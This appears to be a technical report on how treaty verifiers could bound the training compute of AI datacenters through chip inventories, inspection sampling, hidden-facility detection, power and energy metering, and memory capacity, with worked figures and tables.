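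Supply-chain records provide evidence that doesn't come from the operator. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Inspectors would count the silicon wafers there and follow them through the more numerous plants that cut and package them. If a batch disappeared, its last holder would be responsible. A directory would list each chip's number and final owner. A verifier could then subtract the chips confirmed at other sites from an owner's total purchases, and the remainder would be the most that the owner could be hiding at the site in question.

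This works best for new chips. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in existence, and Baker and colleagues suggest only that inspectors might be able to confirm many of them retroactively. Servers in known places might eventually be able to estimate roughly how far away a chip is from how long it takes to reply. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make a different chip reply in its place. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions of this method were at least two years away.

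The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of a nuclear facility by comparing the plans with the actual building and visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms and piping. Baker and colleagues suggest the same checks for datacenters, but only as a supplement to stronger methods. Inspectors can no longer observe the construction of most existing datacenters, so they would have to measure the rooms and look for unexplained space or power cables.

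A chip count is accurate only for the day inspectors make it, so cameras and seals are used to cover the days between visits. Tamper-evident devices show signs of being opened or altered but don't prevent it, so inspectors have to return and examine them. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors review the recordings on site, as the nuclear agency does, and that the operator be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices to check for spying equipment.

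Scher and Thiergart would add perimeter controls if routine visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved. Routine visits would be too infrequent for small compute limits, because a thousand H100s need only days to pass 10^24 FLOP. If chips arrive unrecorded, the verifier can wrongly clear the site. Unrecorded removals don't cause that error, but the removed chips may be running somewhere that nobody monitors. Removal records therefore need to include a destination, and the verifier has to confirm that chips with the same serial numbers arrived there.

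### Peak speed when the vendor may be lying

The figure for each chip's peak speed normally comes from its manufacturer. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, consider the possibility that the designer colludes with the operator, which is most plausible when both are in the same country. The danger for a capacity bound is an understated speed, which would make the bound too low. Chipmakers usually want to advertise high speeds, and buyers of a chip sold worldwide can measure its speed themselves. The concern is therefore greatest for chips that a state designs and uses only at home.

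Running a test program on a suspect chip gives only a lower limit on its speed, because hidden functions in the hardware could slow it down during the test. The verifier needs an upper limit, and Baker and colleagues describe two ways to get one.

A verifier can estimate a chip's speed by comparing it with reference chips of known speed. For example, if two chips have the same area and manufacturing generation, but the vendor rates one at a third of the other's speed, the verifier would want an explanation.

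The more precise way is to take the chip apart. Technicians strip off its layers one at a time and image each layer with a scanning electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faults and gather evidence in intellectual-property disputes. Engineers can then reconstruct the circuits and work out how many operations the chip performs in each clock cycle. The images do not show the clock speed, so the verifier has to measure it separately, for instance from the electromagnetic signals the chip gives off. A chip that performs a million operations per cycle and runs at two billion cycles per second has a peak of 2,000 trillion FLOP/s.

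Baker and colleagues call this kind of scanning technically challenging. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and scanning destroys it. Laboratories could work faster by scanning only the relevant parts or, at greater expense, by stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them at the same time. One analysis covers every chip of the same design, so the cost does not rise with every facility. But inspectors have to choose the samples at random from the operator's racks, because the operator could otherwise hand over a slower chip in the same packaging. The operator might also overclock the chips, running them above their rated clock speed, so inspectors need to add a margin to the measured peak.

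### How many items to check

Inspectors can count every chip in a small facility. In a large one they may have to rely on a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the items in a building is misdeclared, where an item might be a server or a rack. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and s independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of finding at least one misdeclared item is therefore:

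probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 per cent of items are misdeclared, inspectors need 299 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

| Share of items misdeclared | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Once a facility is large, its size hardly affects how many servers inspectors must check. The same 299 checks work for 10,000 servers or a million. In a building with 1,000 servers, 258 checks are enough, because inspectors do not check the same server twice.

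The formula holds only if the operator can't predict the selection or rearrange equipment after learning of it, and if inspectors recognise every misdeclared item they check. If they recognise only half, the number of checks needed for a 1 per cent misdeclaration doubles to 598.

A clean result also does not rule out some undeclared chips. For example, an operator might declare that 65 of a building's 2,000 servers contain eight H100s each and the rest contain none. The declared 520 chips could perform at most 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at their 8-bit peak, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. After 299 clean checks, the inspectors still cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that slightly under 1 per cent of the servers are misdeclared. Twenty servers with eight hidden H100s each would raise the total to 680 chips and the bound to just over 10^25. After 351 clean checks, the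 inspectors can rule out more than 16 misdeclared servers, which keeps the bound just below the threshold.

Even then, the first premise of the capacity argument holds with 95 per cent confidence, not certainty. A full count removes this uncertainty, and it is often practical where the argument is most useful. Against a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a verifier can clear at most about 160 H100s for a year, and these fit in twenty servers of eight chips each.

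Shavit's paper contains a sampling calculation of its own, which answers a different question: how many chips must inspectors examine to find one whose saved snapshots of model weights show that it took part in a forbidden run? In slightly changed notation, the number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−r × M)))] × (M / T)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. Each chip saves r snapshots a day on average, and M is the length of the monitoring period in days. The term H / (a × T × C) is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could complete the run. The next factor is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during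 the period. Their product replaces f in the simpler formula.

Shavit's figures are based on a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a year-long run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs at full speed with no losses from dividing the work. The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice H, because a snapshot from the first H operations does not prove that the run went over the limit.

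| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips examined a year, owner of 1,000 | Owner of 100,000 | Owner of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 (projected model) | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 (projected model) | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip examinations a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active at the nuclear agency in 2021. With a more recent estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide and the same assumed speed per chip, the calculation gives about 469 inspectors.

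These numbers do not apply to checking an inventory. A forbidden run leaves evidence on hundreds or thousands of chips, while a false inventory may be wrong about only a few servers. Shavit's inspectors also draw their samples from a directory of known chips, so they cannot select a chip that is missing from it.

### Monitoring coverage

Monitoring coverage is the share of a facility's chip-hours that the verifier has reliably observed. If a camera failure leaves all of the chips unobserved for one day in ten, coverage is 90 per cent.

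The capacity bound already assumes that every installed chip runs at peak all the time, so a failure to observe those chips at work does not change it. Gaps matter when the operator claims that chips were absent or switched off. The verifier can leave out only the hours for which there is evidence, and has to add the rest back at peak:

bound = peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × (chip-hours present + chip-hours unobserved)

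Suppose 1,000 H100s spend the first half of a 90-day window in sealed storage. If the verifier can confirm this for all 45 days, the 8-bit bound is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the cameras failed for nine of those days, the bound rises to 9.2 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Once 14 days are unobserved, the bound passes the threshold and the verifier can no longer rule out a training run of that size, although there is no evidence that anyone used the chips.

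The verifier also has to account for empty space. If a building has room for 2,000 more H100s and the verifier loses sight of the loading bay, the operator could have brought that many in. Each unobserved day then adds 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP to the upper bound on the site's compute. Floor space, cooling or the building's power supply could limit the number of extra chips, depending on which runs out first.

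The further a facility's capacity is below the limit, the less coverage a verifier needs. A building with 100 H100s and room for only 100 more could perform at most 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, even if it were full the whole time. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the verifier could clear the building for that period without any cameras, provided that the estimate of the available space is right.

However, small gaps at many sites can add up. Baker and colleagues note that a violator could combine unaccounted-for capacity in declared datacenters with capacity in undeclared ones. They propose leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of check at half the overall limit.

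### Chips outside declared facilities

All of these checks apply only to buildings that the verifier knows about. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI to examine how many chips might be elsewhere. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million were attributable to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

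Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is loose, because a million H100s at their 8-bit peak could perform 10^27 FLOP in about six days. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual datacenters, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the total.

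Finding the buildings themselves gets harder as they get smaller.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Outward signs | Detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly workable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible from outside |

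The threshold of about 10 megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise datacenters in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Utilities can also see a steady 10-megawatt load, but that alone doesn't identify a datacenter, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power continuously.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and researchers have studied it very little. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore do not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.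 Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a well-resourced state is hiding the datacenters, are more pessimistic. They suggest that searching for datacenters may work above 50,000 chips, but even there they consider it less reliable than tracking the chips.

People may notice datacenters that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a datacenter underwater. The state would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's employees could report the project. A whistleblower program needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a small group of loyal staff.

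If every new chip is tracked from the factory to a monitored site, the search for hidden facilities is needed only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock of chips can no longer grow. That stock would also matter less as its chips aged and failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML sells the machines that print the chips' finest features.

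### How much doubt to accept

Inspectors can calculate how many checks will give 95 per cent confidence, but someone must decide whether that is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious events. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

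Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not findings from seismology, and each side knew that inspectors might also be spies. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks did not produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification.

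Datacenter inspections would involve a trade-off between verification and secrecy. A chip inventory could show a rival how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities support its military. If 1 per cent of chips are misdeclared, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes 160 more checks, each of which could expose secrets. Governments may disagree about how many checks to allow, depending on whether they worry more about espionage or a hidden training run.

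The parties could also follow the 1963 example and leave out what they cannot verify. They would set the compute limit higher than any site too small to detect could reach. Ten thousand H100s running at their 8-bit peak can perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a single hidden site of that size could not exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP over a one-year window, though several sites sharing a training run might. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, about 160 H100s could reach it in a year, and the parties would have to accept that they might never find a site that small.

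## Power and energy limits as a second check

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so a facility's power supply also limits how much it can compute. Verifiers can calculate this limit without counting chips. Because undeclared chips draw power too, the limit is most useful when the chip count is in doubt, for example if inspectors lost sight of a loading bay and the building has room for more servers.

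Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a site that draws a steady megawatt (MW, a million watts) for 90 days uses about 7.8 × 10^12 joules.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large datacenter at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and the current then passes through backup batteries and power distribution units to the servers. Inside each server, power supplies convert it to direct current and regulators lower the voltage again for the chips. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. The cooling equipment that removes this heat and the heat from the chips also runs on the site's electricity.

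The size of a datacenter in megawatts can mean several things. Site capacity is the most power the whole facility can draw, including cooling. IT capacity covers only the computing equipment, such as servers, storage and network switches. Chip draw covers only the AI chips. Published figures often don't specify which. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power partly from a figure of 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is probably IT capacity, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is site capacity.

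Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. A PUE of 1 would mean all the electricity went to computing equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI datacenters in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all US datacenters. It estimates that the AI figure fell to 1.10 in 2025.

To work out the peak power of a site, Pilz and colleagues use this formula:

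site power = rated power per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

The overhead factor covers processors, memory, network switches and other equipment around the AI chips. Pilz and colleagues set it at 2.03, based on NVIDIA's standard H100 server. An H100 SXM has a rated power of 700 watts, so when the PUE is 1.10, each one needs about 1,560 watts at the grid connection, less than half of which reaches the chip itself.

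By this formula, a facility with 1,000 H100s would have a peak demand of about 1.6 MW. For supercomputers with both figures available, Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times the average during a benchmark, so an average of 1 MW is plausible for this facility.

### Two bounds from electricity

The supply limits the number of chips that can run at once:

maximum running chips = available watts / watts per chip

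Dividing 1 MW by 1,560 watts, which includes the usual power for cooling and other equipment, gives a reasonable estimate of about 640 H100s. An operator might use less power for that equipment, so a verifier who wants a maximum can divide by the chip's own 700 watts instead. This gives 1,429 H100s and assumes that every watt reaches a chip.

Even 1,429 is a maximum only for chips running at their rated power. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, ran H100s with power limits as low as 200 watts. At that level, 1 MW would be enough for 5,000 chips, although each would compute more slowly. For a limit on training compute, the verifier therefore needs to bound the operations directly:

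maximum operations = metered energy × best possible FLOP per joule

An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit format at a rated 700 watts, or about 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If the example facility averaged 1 MW for 90 days, it would use 7.8 × 10^12 joules, enough for about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The energy bound is looser than the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the chip count, and both are above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

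The verifier could tighten the energy bound by subtracting the usual share for cooling and other equipment. With the overhead factor of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.10, the bound falls to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But clearing the facility on that basis would be unsafe, because the bound would rise above the threshold again if the operator's servers or cooling were only 2 per cent more efficient than assumed.

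The energy bound is more useful when the chip count is uncertain. Suppose the building has room for 2,000 more H100s and the verifier cannot show that they were absent. All 3,000 chips could perform 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but a reliable power reading of 1 MW cuts that limit by more than half. A reading can also expose a false declaration. A hundred H100s need only about 0.16 MW at peak, so an operator who declared that many and drew 1 MW would have to explain the other 0.84 MW.

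### Why rated efficiency is not a maximum

The energy bound is strict only if the efficiency figure is at least as high as any the chips can achieve. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its rated power doesn't guarantee such a figure.

A chip's power has a dynamic part, which comes from transistors switching, and a static part, which it uses even when nothing switches. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard equation:

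P = αCV²f + P_static

Here C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If the chip performs N operations per cycle, the dynamic energy per operation is αCV²/N. The frequency cancels out, but a chip running at a lower frequency can usually run at a lower voltage. Reducing the voltage by 10 per cent cuts the dynamic energy per operation by 19 per cent.

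Ujeniya and colleagues measured the effect on 16 H100s and 16 H200s at power limits from 200 to 700 watts. For large 64-bit matrix multiplications, both chips were generally more efficient at lower limits. Above 500 watts, each additional 100 watts raised performance by only about 10 per cent. Going from 500 to 700 watts therefore takes 40 per cent more power for about 21 per cent more performance, so the chips do about 16 per cent more operations per joule at 500 watts than at 700. If the same ratio held for 8-bit work, the energy bound for the example facility would rise from 2.2 × 10^25 to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

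Lowering the power limit improves efficiency only up to a point. At 200 watts, the H200's memory used so much of the available power that its arithmetic units slowed sharply, and efficiency fell. The best limit depends on the chip and the workload, so a verifier would have to find it by testing.

Power draw also depends on the numbers being multiplied, because they affect how many transistors switch. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports tests on a chip of the H100's generation with a 350-watt limit. The chip used less than 200 watts when the inputs were all zeros. With random inputs, it quickly reached 350 watts and had to lower its clock speed. Multiplying zeros doesn't train a model, but the test shows that the energy an instruction uses can vary with its inputs. It also shows why rated efficiency can be too high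 for ordinary work, because a chip at its power limit may run below its peak speed.

Software can also change how much energy a calculation uses. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two methods of 32-bit matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's GB200, a newer chip. One uses the chip's 32-bit units and the other uses its 16-bit units. For larger matrices, the 16-bit method was about 40 per cent more energy-efficient on average. The 32-bit method drew less power but took more than twice as long, so its lower power readings did not mean lower energy use.

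The choice of chip makes a larger difference. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) lists a rated power of 400 watts for the H100 NVL. The chip's dense 8-bit peak is 1,671 trillion FLOP/s, so its rated efficiency is almost 50 per cent higher than the SXM version's. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 needs 2,090 watts of IT power per chip, compared with 1,453 watts for an H100, and is 2.53 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 can therefore perform about 76 per cent more 8-bit operations per joule of IT energy, and 4-bit arithmetic could double its operations per joule.

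| Chip and format | Energy counted | FLOP per joule | Operations from 1 MW for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | Chip only | 2.8 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| H100 NVL, 8-bit | Chip only | 4.2 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | All IT equipment | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| GB200, 8-bit | All IT equipment | 2.4 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| GB200, 4-bit | All IT equipment | 4.8 × 10^12 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

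The rows that count all IT equipment are based on typical servers, so they are estimates. The other rows are closer to upper bounds but still depend on rated efficiency.

A verifier who uses the H100's efficiency to calculate the energy bound therefore needs to know that the building contains no newer chips, though not exactly how many chips it contains. The bound also becomes outdated as hardware becomes more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers' performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the computation possible with a fixed power supply doubles in about two years and four months.

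### Where to put the meters

A meter at the grid connection measures all the electricity the site takes from the grid. Meters closer to the chips measure the chips' electricity use more precisely, but the verifier needs more of them and has to protect each one.

| Position | What the reading includes besides the AI chips | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Cooling, conversion losses and all other equipment | A few standard electricity meters |
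| Power distribution unit for a server | Other processors, fans and losses in the server's power supply | A meter for each server or group of servers |
| Supply to a single chip | Little except parts on the same board | A sensor for each chip, perhaps a redesigned server |
| Sensor built into the chip's board | Little except parts on the same board | No new hardware, but trust in the operator's equipment |

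A site-wide reading includes energy used by equipment other than the AI chips. This can only make an upper bound on the chips' energy use too high, so the bound still holds. To find out how much energy the chips actually used, the verifier would have to subtract the extra consumption, which Baker and colleagues point out introduces error. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a server in which two Blackwell chips could use up to 600 watts each and two ordinary processors were rated at 330 watts each. The total reading also included fans, storage drives and losses in the power supplies.

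Metering the chips individually avoids most of this subtraction. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could require a device between each chip and its power supply, which would mean thousands of devices in a large datacenter. Retrofitting may sometimes be simpler. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of an H200 NVL and took about 200,000 samples a second to recognise different kinds of work. Rapid changes in the current are enough for that purpose. The probe didn't measure voltage or the steady part of the current, so it could not have measured the total energy, which is needed to calculate the bound.

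The power sensors already built into AI chips would be a weak basis for a treaty. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) and *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) both put the error for NVIDIA chips at about 5 per cent, but they differ on the manufacturer's stated error. The first gives it as 5 per cent, which is 35 watts at a draw of 700 watts, and the second gives it as 5 watts.

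Sampling can cause a larger error. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites earlier work that found NVIDIA's monitoring tool samples only about a quarter of the running time on recent chips and therefore under-reports energy. Under-reporting would make the bound too low. The operator also controls the hardware and software that produce these readings.

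Baker and colleagues would secure independent meters much as they would cameras, with tamper-evident packaging and logs that inspectors read on site. The meters would have to take readings often, or at random times, so that the operator could not reduce activity just before each reading. If a meter failed, the verifier would have to assume that the facility used as much power as its supply could deliver. If the example facility could draw 2 MW and its meter stopped for nine of the 90 days, the energy bound would rise by 10 per cent.

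### On-site generation and batteries

A grid meter misses electricity that the facility generates itself. The full sum is:

energy used = energy from the grid + energy generated on site + net energy drawn from storage − energy exported

Datacenters commonly have backup generators, and some have their own power plants. If the example facility drew 1 MW from the grid and another 1 MW from an unmetered generator, the verifier's energy bound would be half the correct value. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting sites for unmetered generators and hidden cables. They also suggest comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output, because nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses ends up as heat.

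Fuel is another check. A 1 MW diesel generator running for 90 days produces 2.16 million kilowatt-hours. At about four kilowatt-hours per litre, it would burn over half a million litres of diesel, which inspectors would probably notice. A permanent gas connection would be less conspicuous, so it would need its own meter.

Batteries barely affect the total energy measured over a long period. A battery that can supply 1 MW for an hour stores 3.6 × 10^9 joules, so emptying it during a 90-day window could add at most about 0.05 per cent of what the facility uses in that time. Any energy used to recharge it has already passed through another meter. A battery matters more for the number of chips that can run at once, because it can briefly provide power beyond the limit of the grid connection.

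### Estimating operations from a power record

The energy bound uses one efficiency figure for the whole window. Baker and colleagues also describe a method in which efficiency varies with what the chips are doing. The verifier estimates the number of operations between times t_a and t_b as:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × OP_per_W(M(t)) dt, from t_a to t_b

P(t) is the chips' power at each moment. OP_per_W is their efficiency in operations per second per watt, or equivalently, operations per joule. M(t) is the set of measurements the verifier uses to infer that efficiency. These could include power, temperature, hours of chip use, cooling type, hardware wear, and reference tests on similar chips. Magnetic measurements might also help.

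Finding the efficiency is the difficult part, because it depends on the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed and the energy lost when circuits are idle. The weather can also affect it. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think efficiency may be possible to model accurately for a given kind of work, but a verifier may not know what the chips were doing. The readings might then fit several possible computing totals, such as one if the chips were training a model and another if they were running one.

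The total covers every operation the hardware performed. For the second half of the method, the verifier compares it with the work that the operator has declared and proved:

operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU / MFU)

A verifier can account for repeated work by using the ratio of hardware to model FLOP utilisation. Suppose the power record indicates 10^25 operations and the operator can prove 6 × 10^24 model operations. If the training software repeats each forward pass, the ratio is 4/3, so the declared work accounts for 8 × 10^24 operations and leaves 2 × 10^24 unexplained. A more cautious verifier would set the ratio at 1, which leaves 4 × 10^24 unexplained. An honest operator that repeats work could fail that test, so Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a maximum ratio. They note that requiring a ratio of 1 would make training considerably less efficient.

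A small experiment in 2026 tested how well power readings can predict training compute. On a workstation with two linked NVIDIA V100s, several generations older than the H100, the researcher ran 88 configurations of a simulated language-model training job, ten times each, and recorded the chips' power, memory activity and traffic over the link between them. The researcher calibrated an estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and used it to predict the number of operations in the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

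A linear model had a median error of 15.1 per cent using all three readings, but only 12.9 per cent using power alone. The best estimator, a small neural network, had a median error of 10.4 per cent. The researcher also ran workloads designed to mislead the estimators. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst configuration the estimated number of operations was 41 per cent too low.

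The ordinary results are encouraging for such simple equipment, but the conditions were favourable. All the jobs used 16-bit arithmetic and kept both chips busy at least 80 per cent of the time on average. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, and losses across a large datacenter are hard to estimate from two chips.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* covers more hardware, with almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. Its models instead predict power from utilisation. The mean error was around 10 per cent with one linear model for each type of chip. Using a separate model for each number format and batch size (the number of training examples a chip processes together) reduced the error to around 1 per cent, but a verifier who relies on power readings alone would not know the number format or batch size.

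Estimating MFU from power, instead of power from MFU, also magnifies the error. At the largest batch size, the A100 (the generation before the H100) used 307 watts on average with an MFU of 28 per cent. Power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of MFU. The mean error in predicted power for this chip, 11 per cent, is about 34 watts at that power. This corresponds to 7.5 points of MFU, or more than a quarter of the computation. When the A100 processed one example at a time, MFU fell to 0.4 per cent but power fell only to 189 watts. High power use is therefore weak evidence of a large amount of training.

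### Estimates and upper bounds

To rule out a large training run, a verifier needs an upper bound on compute as well as an estimate, even when both come from the same meter. With a median error of 10 per cent, half of the estimates are wrong by more than that. If the estimate for a facility is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could still exceed 10^25. Allowing for a 41 per cent under-report, the verifier could clear only facilities with estimates below 5.9 × 10^24. Even this would not be a strict test, because 41 per cent is only the worst result among the workloads that one researcher tried.

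Even without deception, a power figure can be consistent with a wide range of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts correspond to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The uncertainty comes partly from the mix of chips and partly from the power figure itself. The interval is useful for describing the industry, but a treaty verifier would also have to consider possibilities outside it.

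Kimpson and colleagues address the treaty problem more directly. They ask how many hidden operations a power record could fail to exclude if the operator controls the chips and the verifier has a perfect meter. In simplified form, their energy limit is:

hidden operations ≤ (range of energy for declared work + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere between 3 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^12 joules, and that the overhead is known exactly. The verifier can't tell whether the difference of 10^12 joules went into declared or hidden work. At 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, that much energy would be enough for 2.8 × 10^24 hidden operations. Kimpson and colleagues also calculate how much hidden work would fit into the chips' remaining time, and use the smaller of the two limits.

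In measurements on A100s, the worst-case amount of hidden computation was 1.16 times the machine's capacity in its declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Part of the 1.16 comes from combining worst-case assumptions that may not be possible together. However, a schedule constructed to use the same energy as honest work still included hidden operations equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. For a facility with a declared capacity of 10^25 FLOP, that would be at least 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

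Power readings are much more informative when the verifier has more access. For example, if the verifier can rerun the declared work at the clock speed and voltage observed in the facility, the range of energy that work could have used becomes much narrower. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to 0.059. But rerunning the work requires access to the code or a trusted system that can run it confidentially, and the capacity argument was attractive mainly because it needed neither.

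The 0.059 figure also depends on two assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place, which a verifier cannot confirm with a power meter. They also take the lowest energy per operation from their own tests, so the bound would fail if other software or settings used less. A bound based on chip count and peak speed doesn't depend on energy per operation, so if the inventory is reliable, a verifier should use that bound and keep the meter as a check on the inventory.

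## What memory capacity can rule out

Memory limits the size of the model a facility can train, while chip speed and electricity limit how many operations it can perform. Every AI chip has its own fast memory (80 GB on an H100). During training, the chips together normally hold the whole model in this memory, along with other data that takes up several times as much space. The chips' total memory therefore sets a rough maximum on the number of parameters.

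### What the chips have to hold

Training fills memory with four main kinds of data:

- the weights, which are the model itself
- the gradients, which indicate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error
- the optimiser state, a record of past gradients that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each parameter
- the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs

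Adam, one of the most popular optimisers, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training, the chips do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit formats, which are fast. But many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number, so the optimiser also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and applies the updates to that. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and a 32-bit number takes four.

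| What the chips store for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated the memory needed to train GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights fit in 3 GB, but training it takes at least 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, before counting activations. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure.

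The total leaves out activations because they depend on how much text the chips process at once. For GPT-2, a batch of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens each needs around 60 GB, more than everything in the table combined. Chips also need temporary working space, and some free memory is split into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of usable memory with over 30 per cent still free. A verifier can ignore all of this because doing so only overestimates the maximum model size.

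### The largest model that fits

The maximum follows from a division:

maximum parameters = total accelerator memory / bytes per parameter

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which at 16 bytes per parameter is enough for 80 billion parameters. The example facility's 1,000 H100s have 80,000 GB, enough for 5 trillion.

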